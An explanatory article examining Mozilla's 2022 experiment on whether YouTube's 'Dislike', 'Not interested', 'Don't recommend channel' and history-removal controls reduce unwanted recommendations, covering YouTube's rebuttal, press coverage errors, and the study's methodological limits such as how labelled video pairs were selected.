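# YouTube's rebuttal of the "Does This Button Work?" study, and how the study was received

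## What did the study test, and what did it report?

In September 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published an experiment on YouTube's feedback buttons, the icons and menu items that let viewers reject a suggested video. YouTube uses a recommender system, which is software that chooses which items, here videos, to show each user. The company tells viewers that they can steer this system. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested that claim with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?*. They concluded that the buttons do have an effect, but that even the best of them prevents fewer than half of the recommendations the researchers counted as bad. YouTube disputed the study, and much of the dispute is about what the researchers counted.

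The Mozilla Foundation is a non-profit that owns the Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox browser. Becca Ricks led the study's survey and interviews. Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist, led the analysis of the experiment. Mozilla says McCrosky worked with Chico Camargo's computer science group at the University of Exeter and with data scientists from the consultancy Thoughtworks.

The Mozilla study tested four user controls. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are in a drop-down menu on each recommendation. "Dislike" is the thumbs-down button on a video's page. "Remove from watch history" takes more effort, because the viewer has to open the watch history, find the video and click an X beside it. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) call the Mozilla study the first quantitative study of such buttons on YouTube.

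YouTube presented some of these controls as ways to shape recommendations. *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (Lodewick, 2022) quotes a help page that lists "several ways to influence these recommendations and search results", including removing videos from the watch history. Mozilla found that YouTube also suggested "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". YouTube's suggestions did not include "Dislike", but the researchers added it because it seemed a reasonable thing for a viewer to try.

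The study grew out of complaints people made to Mozilla during an earlier investigation, *YouTube Regrets* (2021), that they did not feel in control of what YouTube showed them. For that investigation, 37,380 people volunteered data and reported 3,362 videos that they regretted coming across. YouTube's recommendations accounted for 71% of the reports. To find out why people felt they lacked control, the design organisation Superbloom, then called Simply Secure, opened a new YouTube account and mapped every route to a control. It found few options, all of which let viewers reject a video only after YouTube had recommended it. When someone pressed "Not interested" and gave a reason, YouTube told them it would "tune" their recommendations but did not explain what that meant.

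None of this showed whether the buttons worked. Mozilla announced the experiment in *Browser extension investigates whether people receive unwanted recommendations, even after opting out* (2021). In it, advocacy manager Brandi Geurkink said the research would establish whether the controls worked or were "purely cosmetic", like the "door close" button in an elevator.

### How the experiment worked

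Volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video and recommendation they saw on YouTube. The extension also recorded what YouTube recommended to them.

Mozilla, which likened the design to a medical trial, randomly assigned each participant, with equal odds, to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the added button sent YouTube a signal, a different one for each group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, the button was a placebo and sent nothing. The remaining group saw no added button, which let the researchers check whether an easier button leads people to give more feedback.

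The study included a placebo group because recommendations change over time even without feedback. A viewer who rejects a video about a controversy may see less of it a month later because the controversy has died down. People in the control group also picked out videos they did not want, so their later recommendations provide an estimate of what YouTube would have recommended if it had received no signal. Mozilla told volunteers in its privacy notice that pressing the study's button might send no feedback, and that YouTube's own buttons would keep working.

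A rejected video is one on which a participant pressed "Stop Recommending". Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative chapter of the report, matches each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards, and each match is a video pair. Mozilla calls a pair a bad recommendation if a research assistant or a machine-learning model judged the two videos too similar. Suppose someone rejects a vaccine-sceptical video, and YouTube then recommends a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptical video. That makes three pairs, and the pair with the two vaccine-sceptical videos is a bad recommendation. The bad recommendation rate is the share of a group's video pairs that are bad recommendations.

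A participant who has rejected five videos adds five pairs with each new recommendation, so people who reject many videos or use YouTube a lot count more towards the rate. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, reports that averaging by rejected video or by participant instead did not meaningfully change the findings.

The data run from 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022. After the researchers removed 116 accounts that behaved like bots, scripts or "very unusual people", 22,722 participants remained. The comparison between the buttons uses data from only the 6,147 participants, a little over a quarter, who rejected at least one video. They made 30,314 rejections, about five each, so the experiment was still large.

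Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the summary page for the public, lists 567,880,195 "Videos Analyzed". That figure is the number of recommendations YouTube made to the participants, so one popular video can be counted thousands of times. The researchers gathered titles, transcripts and other details for a little over six million videos, which let them analyse 162,983,496 video pairs.

There were too many pairs to compare them all by eye, so Mozilla contracted 24 graduate students at Exeter, for 20 hours each, to label some of them. As Mozilla describes it, the students saw the thumbnail, title and other details of both videos, could click through and watch if needed, and then marked the pair as similar or not and gave a reason. They had a written policy on what counted as similarity, such as a shared subject or similar political or social opinions. They labelled 44,434 pairs, or about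 40 seconds per pair if they worked their full hours. They called 75% of the pairs acceptable and 22% bad, and were unsure about 3%.

The published examples illustrate the standard. One participant rejected a Fox News clip called "Tucker: Justin Trudeau is attacking human rights", and YouTube later recommended "Tucker: why is trans community running everything?", which has the same host and channel but a different subject. Another participant rejected "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week", a medical story from a long series with near-identical titles, and the extension removed it from the watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube still recommended dozens of episodes from the series, including the cookie-dough one.

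The researchers also used the labels to train a model to estimate the similarity of all the other pairs. The model compares the two videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts, considers whether they come from the same channel, and estimates the probability that they are similar. It did better than its developers had expected, but Mozilla concedes that it was "not quite accurate enough" for the subtle differences between the groups, so the researchers compared the buttons using the students' labels instead.

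The students began by labelling random pairs, but for most of the period the researchers used an early version of the model to choose pairs across a wide range of predicted probabilities, from almost certainly fine to almost certainly bad. They did this partly to improve the model and partly to calibrate it. The labelled pairs are therefore not a random sample, which has a large effect on how the results look.

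### The rates and the reductions

Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* gives the rate of bad recommendations for each group. The rate was 39% of labelled pairs in the control group and 22% in the "Don't recommend channel" group, a difference of 17 percentage points. Mozilla's best-known figures, the percentages of bad recommendations "prevented", are relative reductions, which divide this difference by the control group's rate. For "Don't recommend channel", that is 17 divided by 39, or about 44%.

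| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate, labelled pairs | Fall from control group, in points | Relative reduction from these rounded rates | Reduction Mozilla published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | – | – | – |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 4 | 10% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 4 | 10% | 11% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 11 | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 17 | 44% | 43% |

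Rounding explains the small mismatches. A control rate printed as 39% may be anywhere from 38.5% to 39.5%, and a rate printed as 35% anywhere from 34.5% to 35.5%. The true reduction for "Dislike" could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 13%, a range that includes both published figures, 11% and 12%.

The 39% is a share of video pairs. Tubefilter mistakenly describes it as the share of control-group participants who received bad recommendations. It is also not a share of everything YouTube recommended. Mozilla's summary page describes the chart as covering "high-risk video pairs assessed by our research assistants", and "high-risk" probably means only part of what the students labelled, because bad recommendations made up 22% of all the labelled pairs, and five groups with rates from 22% to 39% could hardly average 22%.

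In the control group, where the button did nothing, Mozilla used the model to estimate that about 2.3% of all pairs, labelled or not, were bad recommendations. The rate was much higher, about 39%, among the control group's pairs behind the chart, because the researchers had looked for pairs that were likely to be similar.

Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that the rates for labelled pairs do not represent all recommendations, but says the comparisons between groups are still valid. If the labelled pairs allow a fair comparison and the relative reductions carry over to all pairs, "Don't recommend channel" would cut the rate from about 23 in 1,000 to about 13.

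Mozilla's descriptions of the result vary. The executive summary calls the effect of the controls "negligible", which is hard to reconcile with a button that removes 43% of bad recommendations, though the word suits "Dislike" and "Not interested" better. The researchers are more careful in the quantitative chapter, where they call the effect measurable but small, and "inadequate" for someone who wants the videos to stop. They suggest that YouTube may treat "Don't recommend channel" and history removal as stronger signals, but note that they cannot see how its system handles any of the controls.

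The controls had somewhat more effect on homepage recommendations, the videos suggested on YouTube's front page, than on sidebar recommendations, which appear beside a video that someone is watching. Mozilla tentatively suggested that YouTube gives past feedback less weight while a video is playing because it already has a good deal of information about what the person wants. Bad recommendation rates fell in the weeks after a rejection, but they also fell in the control group, and the advantage of the real buttons over the placebo did not change significantly. "Don't recommend channel" mostly, but not always, stopped recommendations from the rejected channel itself.

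### The one-click button

The researchers used the group without a "Stop Recommending" button to test a different question, whether people would give more feedback if doing so were easier. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button takes one. For each participant, the researchers divided the number of feedback actions by the number of videos watched, counting presses of both YouTube's own controls and "Stop Recommending".

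Participants who had the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with about 37 for those without it. That difference was not statistically significant, because participants varied widely. When the researchers left out everyone who had submitted feedback more than 50 times, the averages dropped to 50 and 23, and the difference became strongly significant. The results indicate that people use an easier button more, at least if they installed an extension for the purpose. The researchers also checked whether the button got in the way, and found that participants who had it did not watch significantly fewer videos.

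This result is about how much feedback people give, not whether YouTube acts on it. The 80 and the 50 also include the control group's presses, which never reached YouTube.

### The survey

Mozilla also invited everyone who installed the extension to answer a survey about a time they had tried to control their recommendations. The chapter on the answers, *‘Nothing changed’*, draws on 2,757 responses from December 2021 to April 2022 and on interviews with five of the respondents. The questions were open-ended, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories afterwards.

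The researchers excluded 596 responses that did not mention using YouTube's controls. Of the people who had used them, 39.3% felt that the controls had not changed their recommendations at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% described a mixed result. In the mixed group, nearly a quarter said that their recommendations improved at first but the unwanted videos gradually returned. Others said that "Don't recommend channel" removed the channel, but similar videos from other channels then appeared. One respondent, who kept getting music theory videos, estimated that they had gone from half of the homepage to perhaps a sixth.

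Mozilla warns that the respondents do not represent YouTube's users. They had chosen to download a tool called RegretsReporter, and many probably came with a grievance. Even so, just over half of those who had used the controls reported a change or a mixed result. Fewer than two in five felt that the controls changed nothing, but Mozilla writes on the summary page, without giving a number, that people feel using them "does not change their recommendations at all".

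The survey's 39.3% and the experiment's 39% are unrelated. The survey figure is a share of respondents who had used YouTube's controls, based on their impressions. The experiment's figure is a share of labelled video pairs, all from people whose button sent nothing to YouTube.

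## How did YouTube answer, and how did the press report the dispute?

YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez gave much the same statement to several news outlets. She mainly objected that Mozilla had judged the controls by something YouTube does not intend them to do. In the versions the outlets printed, she did not dispute any of Mozilla's percentages.

The fullest version appeared in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Hernandez made four claims:

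- YouTube gives viewers control over recommendations, including the ability to block a video or a channel.
- The controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because that could harm viewers, for example by creating echo chambers, where people meet only opinions they already share.
- Mozilla's report does not take into account how YouTube's systems "actually work", so the company could learn little from it.
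- YouTube welcomes academic research, and had recently given researchers more access to its Data API, an interface through which software can request information about videos.

Most outlets printed less of the statement than this. Gizmodo, which received it by email, and 9to5Google, which copied it from the technology site The Verge, both reported what YouTube said the controls do not do but left out its first claim, about what they do.

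YouTube also gave The Verge a more specific account, which is the easiest version of its reply to test. According to a news report headlined *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, Hernandez said that Mozilla's definitions did not match how the tools work, because "Not interested" applies to one video and "Don't recommend channel" to one channel.

### Did YouTube tell viewers they could avoid a topic?

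YouTube's claim about topics disputes Mozilla's criterion for a bad recommendation, not its measurements. The Exeter students could mark a pair of videos as bad because they shared a subject or a political opinion. If "Not interested" applies to only one video, the button has not failed when someone rejects a clip about a war and later gets a different clip about the same war, and the 11% reduction that Mozilla measured would be a side effect.

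The strength of this defence depends on what YouTube had told viewers, and none of the statements cited here promised to remove a topic. In June 2018, on its page *Remove recommended content from Home*, YouTube told people to select "Not interested" to "remove the video from your feed", which fits Hernandez's account. It added that this feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations", which suggests a wider effect but leaves its size open. In January 2022, while the experiment was running, YouTube said it took a "Not interested" click to mean that the viewer did not want a video or channel "at that time", and a dislike to mean that the viewer probably had not enjoyed the video.

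YouTube has been more open about watch history. A February 2025 copy of its *Manage your recommendations & search results* advises people who keep getting "a subject you're not interested in" to remove a video they watched on that topic, which "may reduce the chance of similar recommendations". The copy dates from more than two years after the study, so it cannot show what the participants had read. But it suggests that it is fair to judge this control by how many similar recommendations follow, and the 29% reduction Mozilla measured is consistent with "may reduce the chance".

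So Mozilla held "Not interested" and "Dislike" to a higher standard than YouTube had set for them. But YouTube had given people reason to think that rejecting a video would affect more than that video, so it was reasonable for Mozilla to measure how much. The claim that the buttons affect only a single video is also hard to reconcile with a later experiment by Liu and colleagues, who found that "Not interested" can reduce recommendations on a whole topic.

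Mozilla partly anticipated the objection. The researchers noted that viewers might read "Don't recommend channel" and history removal as instructions, but "Dislike" and "Not interested" only as expressions of preference. In the report, Mozilla recommended that YouTube label each control with its effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", rather than the signal it sends, such as "I don't like this recommendation".

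Mozilla also drafted text explaining to viewers that "Don't recommend channel" reliably reduces recommendations from the selected channel, but that similar channels might still appear. Hernandez told The Verge something similar. The two sides largely agree about what this button does, but disagree about whether it is enough and whether YouTube had made it clear.

### Does "Don't recommend channel" block a channel?

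YouTube did make a definite promise about this button. It introduced the button in *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos* (2019), which told viewers that after pressing it they "should no longer see videos from that channel suggested". They might still find the videos by subscribing, searching, or visiting the channel's page or the Trending tab. The 2025 help page is firmer, and tells viewers they can "make sure" that a channel's videos stay out of their recommendations.

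For Mozilla's results on this point, the researchers only had to check whether two videos came from the same channel, not judge how similar they were. In the control group, about 0.4% of the recommendations that followed a rejection came from the rejected video's channel, compared with about 0.1% in the "Don't recommend channel" group. Because both figures are rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 57% to 89%.

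That is a large cut, larger than the 43% in Mozilla's headline, but it does not block the channel completely. YouTube made about 25,000 recommendations per participant during the study. At a rate of one in 1,000, someone who received that many after rejecting a channel would still be recommended it about 25 times.

Mozilla could not rule out that, in some of these cases, participants had given YouTube a reason to set their feedback aside, perhaps by finding one of the channel's videos through search and watching it. The researchers thought this unlikely to explain every case, and saw the same pattern when they looked only at the first week after a rejection. That check leaves less time for a change of mind but does not exclude one, since a participant could still have watched such a video within the week. The evidence makes it likely that the button sometimes fails, but does not show how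 often.

The researchers also looked separately at pairs in which the two videos came from different channels. For these pairs, the control group's bad recommendation rate was closer to 30% than 40%, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. "Don't recommend channel" was still the most effective of the four controls, which is odd if it affects only one channel. Mozilla suggested that people who see less of a channel may click on fewer videos of that kind, so YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of their interest, or that YouTube may treat the button as more general negative feedback. Only the first explanation is compatible with what Hernandez told The Verge, but the data cannot distinguish between the two.

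Hernandez's claim that viewers can block a single video remains untested. Mozilla's quantitative chapter gives no figure for how often a rejected video itself came back after participants in the "Not interested" group pressed the button. The cookie-dough video did come back, but the extension had removed it from the watch history, which is a different control from "Not interested".

### How the systems work, and who may study them

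In the published statements, Hernandez did not specify what Mozilla had misunderstood about YouTube's systems, apart from the scope of the buttons. Tubefilter took her to mean that YouTube considers much more than likes and dislikes. YouTube's explanation from January 2022 supports that reading. The company described a system that learns from over 80 billion signals, including clicks, time spent watching, survey answers, likes and dislikes, and weighs them differently for each person. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, the system gives their shares little weight.

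This may well explain why one dislike has so little effect against a long viewing history, but it does not undermine the experiment. The same system, using the same kinds of signal, also chose the control group's recommendations, so the comparison shows what pressing a button adds, however the system works internally. Knowing how it works would help explain why the effect is small. Mozilla complained that YouTube does not publish enough detail for outsiders to work this out, and Gizmodo pointed out that this makes Hernandez's criticism a criticism of YouTube itself.

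Mozilla had already discussed the offer of data access in its report. YouTube announced the research programme soon after the European Parliament adopted the Digital Services Act, a law that requires large platforms to open data to vetted researchers. As far as Mozilla could tell, the programme supplied the same data as the public API, with higher request limits for some applicants. This would have made it much easier for the researchers to collect titles and other details of videos, but it would not have given them data on what people watched, what YouTube recommended to them or how they responded, which is what the experiment measured.

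Mozilla was not eligible in any case, because YouTube restricted the programme to researchers at accredited academic institutions. The computer scientists at Exeter might have qualified, but they would have faced the same gap in the data, so the offer did little to answer this study.

### Echo chambers and autonomy

Hernandez's worry about echo chambers is partly justified, because Mozilla's standard covers opinions as well as subjects. A control that scored perfectly would let people remove an opinion from their recommendations by rejecting one video that expressed it. Someone might do this while annoyed and never find out what they had stopped seeing.

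The worry applies less to other material. Mozilla's examples of rejected videos include a countdown of horror-film endings and live webcams from the war in Ukraine, and it is hard to see how watching fewer horror clips would narrow people's political views. Hernandez said only that topic filters "could" have bad effects, and gave no evidence in the published statements that they would.

YouTube also filters a good deal itself. In its January 2022 explanation, YouTube said it does not proactively recommend "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, unless the viewer subscribes to the channel. It promotes sources it considers authoritative on subjects such as politics and medicine, and offers buttons for choosing recommendations by topic. YouTube could reply that limiting misinformation is different from hiding a viewpoint, and that picking a topic to browse is different from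 banning one. Those distinctions are reasonable, but they still leave YouTube to decide which kinds of filtering are good for viewers.

Researchers writing for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, found that without topic filters, YouTube's recommender does not lead the vast majority of users towards extremist videos, but does push them into a narrower ideological range, which they called a "(very) mild ideological echo chamber". This finding can support either side of the argument over topic filters, because an echo chamber forms without them, but it is mild enough that they could make it worse.

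Mozilla researcher McCrosky told The New York Times, in a remark that Tubefilter quotes, that platforms should respect "human autonomy and dignity" and listen to what people tell them, instead of feeding them whatever the company expects them to consume. In Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, Ricks, also a Mozilla researcher, called it "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate" when platforms infer people's preferences from passively collected data. She said the platforms could ask people what they want.

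People do not always want more of what they watch. Participants told Mozilla about "guilty pleasures", clickbait that drew them in and videos they had clicked by accident. A recommender system that learns from viewing will tend to treat all of these as interests, and a feedback button gives viewers a chance to correct it. Mozilla therefore wanted YouTube to consider giving feedback more weight than watch time, and to let people exclude keywords, accounts and types of content.

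YouTube surveys some viewers about videos they have watched, asking them to rate each one from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and uses the responses to train a model that predicts how other viewers would rate videos. But these surveys measure how much viewers liked a video, not what they would like to avoid.

A clearly labelled topic block that viewers could undo would remove much of the risk of their narrowing their recommendations by accident. It would not stop people from deliberately avoiding opposing views. In their case the two arguments conflict, and measuring the existing buttons cannot settle that conflict.

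### How the press covered it

Eight of twelve news reports on the study included some form of YouTube's reply. They were the reports in Android Central, Gizmodo, 9to5Google and Tubefilter, *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* and The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. The Independent received no answer from YouTube before publication, so it quoted the statement YouTube had given The New York Times.

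The other four articles included no reply from YouTube. Lodewick, writing for Fortune, asked YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, for comment and heard nothing. Neither Engadget's report nor Drescher's *YouTube’s dislike button is barely functional, says Mozilla* in Digital Trends includes a response. The omission is especially unfortunate in Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, which explains the placebo group and the comparison of video pairs better than most but doesn't tell readers that YouTube rejected the study's measure.

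Only three of the twelve warned that the volunteers might not be typical. Tubefilter said this about the people who installed the extension, Gizmodo repeated Mozilla's own warning about the survey respondents, and TechRadar applied that warning to the whole study. Only Tubefilter mentioned that Mozilla has a commercial interest, because its Firefox browser competes with Chrome, which is made by YouTube's owner, Google. Readers should know about the rivalry, but it is not evidence of a fault in the experiment.

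Several reports contain plain errors.

| Source | What readers were told | What Mozilla reported |
|---|---|---|
| Drescher | "Dislike" "does nothing for the algorithm" | It prevented 12% of bad recommendations |
| Drescher | 67% of rejected videos resurfaced | The quantitative chapter has no such figure, and counts similar videos, not returns of the same one |
| TechRadar | At worst, the tools increase the number of unwanted videos | All four controls reduced the rate |
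| TechRadar | 39.3% of participants saw no change | This was a share of survey respondents who had used the controls |
| Tubefilter | 39% of control-group participants received bad recommendations | This was a share of labelled video pairs |
| 9to5Google | Participants watched nearly half a billion videos | YouTube made about 568 million recommendations, many of the same videos |

Some of these mistakes come from mixing up the survey and the experiment. TechRadar's claim that the tools can backfire may be one of them, since a survey respondent quoted by the Washington Examiner felt that giving more negative feedback made things worse. Gizmodo reported that YouTube often replaces a blocked channel with similar ones and attributed this finding to the review of 40,000 video pairs, but it was a complaint from the survey. In the experiment, "Don't recommend channel" reduced similar videos from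 other channels too.

None of the twelve reports gave Mozilla's estimate that about 2.3% of all video pairs in the control group were bad recommendations. Readers who learn only that the best button lets through more than half of unwanted videos could easily think that such videos fill the homepage.

Mozilla's own wording encouraged the stronger headlines. At the launch, India TV (2022) quoted "negligible" from the summary rather than the more careful "measurable" from the quantitative chapter. Mozilla uses the word "meager" on its public web page, which also includes a petition, but after reporting that people feel the controls change nothing, it adds, "They're right." A journalist who read no further could conclude that the buttons do nothing.

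Popular Science also repeated Mozilla's conclusion that YouTube "is not really that interested in hearing what its users really want". The experiment cannot support a claim about motives, because different reasons for giving feedback little weight would produce the same small effect. YouTube might prefer to keep people watching, or one rejected video might reveal little about what the viewer objected to.

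## What could the study show, and what could it not?

The experiment's firmest result is that pressing a working button changes what YouTube later recommends to real people. A survey cannot establish this, because someone who pressed "Not interested" and then saw fewer unwanted videos does not know what YouTube would have recommended otherwise. The experiment's placebo group provided that comparison.

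Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so on average the groups should have started with the same tastes, viewing habits and annoyance with YouTube. The button had the same label and purpose in every group that had one, so the signal it sent could not have affected who pressed it the first time. The signal could have affected later presses, because someone whose button works may find less to reject afterwards. The groups' later rejections may therefore not match as closely as their first ones.

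The "Don't recommend channel" group got far fewer recommendations from the rejected channel itself. This is the best evidence of an effect, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of similarity.

Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later than that. Bad recommendations generally became less common over time, and Mozilla suggests this may be because YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of a person's interest in a topic they rarely watch. Without a placebo group, the researchers would have credited the buttons with this decline too.

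On its summary page, Mozilla quotes a participant who complains that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". The experiment did not find this on average. The working buttons' advantage over the placebo did not change significantly over time, though the experiment could have missed a small decline.

### What the buttons sent, and what else YouTube received

The experiment separated the four controls less cleanly than the group names imply. According to Mozilla's technical notes for the extension, in three of the four groups with a working button, the extension sent a "dislike" whenever it could not send the intended signal. Mozilla does not mention this substitution in its methods chapter.

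This substitution may have happened often in the "Remove from watch history" group, because people can reject a recommended video they have never watched, and it then isn't in their history to remove. If half the presses in that group sent a dislike instead, and those had the 12% effect that Mozilla measured for "Dislike", history removal itself would have had to prevent about 46% of bad recommendations to produce the published average of 29%. Mozilla doesn't report the number of substitutions, so the true figure could be much closer to 29%, but the published results may understate the effect of both stronger controls.

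Participants could also keep using YouTube's own buttons. If people in the placebo group noticed that nothing had changed and used "Don't recommend channel" instead, their recommendations would have improved too, and the gap between the groups would have shrunk. The extension recorded these presses, but Mozilla does not report how they differed between the placebo group and the others. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra press on top of whatever people already do, which is smaller than the effect of using the controls compared with never using them.

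People may also have left some groups at higher rates than others. In the extension's notes, Mozilla asked participants not to uninstall it if they disliked their group. People with a placebo button had more reason to give up, and if the most frustrated of them left early, those who remained would no longer be fully comparable with the other groups. Mozilla does not report how many people left each group.

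### Similar videos and unwanted videos

The researchers used similarity to the rejected video to judge whether each later recommendation was unwelcome, rather than asking participants. Mozilla admits in its account of the model that it cannot define similarity precisely, and gives the example of video games. Two videos about different games may look alike to someone with no interest in games, but a fan easily sees the difference and may be glad to see one after rejecting the other.

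The students could also miss recommendations that a participant would not want. Their written policy included a category for the "same type of undesirable content", but they had to guess what the participant had found undesirable. A person who rejects a cooking video because of its misleading title may next get a misleadingly titled video about cars, and a student could easily judge that pair acceptable.

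Errors of this kind should affect every group. Mozilla describes a labelling tool that displayed details of the two videos, with no mention of the participant's group, so the students had no obvious way to favour one button. Mozilla also discarded the work of a handful of students who made many mistakes. But an error that affects every group can still make a button look less effective than it is. The students called about 39 of every 100 labelled pairs in the control group bad. Suppose participants would have welcomed 9 of those 39 videos, and no button removes those 9. "Don't recommend channel" would then have prevented 17 of the 30 truly unwanted videos, or 57%, instead of 17 of 39, or 44%.

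Mozilla concedes in its methods chapter that pressing a button once need not block a whole topic, and that a user's later activity may justify recommending more videos like the one they rejected. It argues that people can still fairly expect the buttons to work, because they are the only tools YouTube offers for preventing unwanted recommendations. That is a reasonable basis for criticising YouTube's design, but it does not show how many of the remaining bad recommendations YouTube should have held back.

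People in the placebo group could also go on watching similar videos, so this objection doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups. The remaining bad recommendations are harder to interpret. Some may appear because YouTube gives the button little weight, and others because the person rejected one war video and then watched three more.

This could also help explain why the controls had less effect in the sidebar than on the homepage, which Mozilla tentatively attributed to YouTube giving feedback less weight there. Sidebar recommendations may also follow the current video closely, so a person who opens a video on a subject similar to the one they rejected would see more like it in the sidebar, whatever they had pressed. The researchers randomised the buttons but not what people watched, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

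### Who took part, and how much each person counted

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not make the volunteers typical of YouTube's users. Mozilla says in the description of its public dataset that it promoted the study mainly to its own network, with some paid promotion, and that participants knew it was collecting their data. The extension had an English interface and ran only on desktop versions of Firefox and Chrome.

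The desktop restriction matters because many people also use YouTube on a phone or television. What they watch there can affect the same account's recommendations, but the extension recorded neither that viewing nor any feedback they gave on those devices. The volunteers may also have had longer viewing histories than most people, in which case one press of a button might have less effect. It is hard to say whether the buttons would work better or worse for an average viewer.

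Treating each video pair as a separate piece of evidence is also a problem. If someone rejects one episode of a series and YouTube recommends thirty more, that counts as thirty bad recommendations, but they all come from one person's experience with one series. Mozilla got similar results with other ways of averaging, which addresses the worry that a few heavy users produced the results but doesn't show how precise they are.

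A rough calculation shows that repetition among the labelled pairs is more likely to undermine the result for "Dislike" than the one for "Don't recommend channel". If the five groups had equal shares of the pairs, each had about 8,900. The gap between the placebo and "Dislike" was 4 percentage points. If all the pairs were independent, that would be more than five times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If repetition made the pairs worth only a tenth as many independent ones, the gap would be less than twice its standard error, and chance could plausibly explain it. The 17-point gap for "Don't recommend channel" would still be nearly eight times its standard error. The true loss of precision may be smaller or larger, and the text of Mozilla's quantitative chapter gives no margins of error for the rates.

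### How the choice of labelled pairs affects the result

The hardest problem is how the researchers chose the pairs for the students to label. The students could label only about one in 3,700 of the available pairs. If the researchers had chosen all of these at random, and 2.3% of them were bad, the students would have found about 1,000 bad recommendations, or 200 per group, which is too few to detect a 12% reduction reliably. The researchers instead used the model to choose most of the pairs. This gave the students many more pairs of similar videos, and they found nearly 10,000 bad recommendations.

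The drawback is that the groups' rates do not describe what users saw, though Mozilla maintains that comparisons between the groups are still valid. In its account of the model, Mozilla also argues that random assignment tends to balance the model's biases across the groups. But random assignment only makes the groups alike at the start. Once the buttons begin to change people's recommendations, the model is choosing from a different set of pairs in each group.

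An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the placebo group and a group with a working button have 100,000 pairs each, and the model rates the similarity of every pair as either high or low. In the placebo group, 4,000 pairs score high, and 2,000 of those are bad. The other 96,000 score low, and 300 of those are bad. The placebo group's bad recommendation rate is therefore 2.3%.

Now suppose the button works by making similar videos rarer. It halves the number of high-scoring pairs to 2,000, of which 1,000 are bad, and low-scoring pairs replace those removed. The rate falls to 1.3%, a true reduction of 43%. The reduction the researchers would measure depends on how they choose pairs for labelling.

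| How the researchers choose pairs | Placebo group's rate | Working button's rate | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.3% | 1.3% | 43% |
| One in 4 high-scoring and one in 96 low-scoring pairs, in both groups | 25.2% | 16.6% | 34% |
| 500 high-scoring and 500 low-scoring pairs from each group | 25.2% | 25.2% | 0% |

When the researchers take 500 high-scoring pairs from each group, half of those pairs are bad in both groups. The button only reduced the number of high-scoring pairs, so its effect disappears when the researchers fix that number in advance. When they take the same fraction from both groups, the students find fewer bad pairs in the group with the working button. But the students also label fewer pairs from that group in total, so the rate of bad pairs falls by less than it should.

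Mozilla's comparison would hold if the button instead left the number of high-scoring pairs at 4,000 but reduced the share of them that were bad by 43%, and did the same among the low-scoring pairs. All three methods would then give the right answer. This could happen if the button removed similar videos that the model could not distinguish from harmless ones.

The researchers could also have corrected for the selection by weighting each labelled pair according to how many unlabelled pairs it represented. But that would have brought the control group's rate close to 2.3%, so the 39% figure cannot include such a correction.

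Selection can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. Suppose half of the placebo group's 2,300 bad pairs have low scores, and the button has no effect on low-scoring pairs but halves the share of high-scoring pairs that are bad. The true reduction is then 25%. If the students label 500 low-scoring and 500 high-scoring pairs from each group, they will measure a reduction of about 48%, because nearly all the bad pairs in their sample will have high scores, and the button works on those.

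Mozilla found clear differences between the groups, so the selection cannot have hidden every difference. To judge how far the selection distorted the published percentages, readers would need to know how many pairs with each score the researchers took from each group. Mozilla's methods chapter does not give these numbers.

In *Enable predictions for RegretsReporter video similarity model*, a request to Mozilla's data engineers, jessed describes a plan to update the model every day for a couple of weeks and ideally recalculate its predictions each time. The scores may therefore have changed while the students were working. The request does not mention the experiment's groups.

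The public data cannot settle the question either. The fields Mozilla lists for this study include dates, countries, titles and channels, but not the participant, the experiment group or the students' labels, so nobody can use them to recalculate the 43%. The remaining places to look for the sampling rule are the project's public code and the PDF edition of the report.

Mozilla could remove much of the doubt without collecting new data. The students labelled randomly chosen pairs during the first days of labelling, and the rates among those pairs would provide a rough check. Mozilla could also publish the model's estimates for the other four groups, as it has given only the control group's.

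### What the reduction would mean per 1,000 recommendations

If the published reductions apply to all recommendations, someone who has rejected one video would get about 13 bad recommendations in 1,000 with "Don't recommend channel", instead of about 23. Removing the video from the watch history would lower the number to about 16, and "Dislike" or "Not interested" would lower it to about 20.

Participants who rejected anything rejected about five videos on average, and each rejected video has its own set of pairs. At a rate of 2.3% for each video, someone who had rejected five could get up to 115 bad recommendations in 1,000, and "Don't recommend channel" would cut that to about 66. The number would be lower if some recommendations resembled more than one rejected video. So the problem can be more noticeable than one would expect from that rate, though most of what YouTube recommends would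 still be unlike anything the person rejected.

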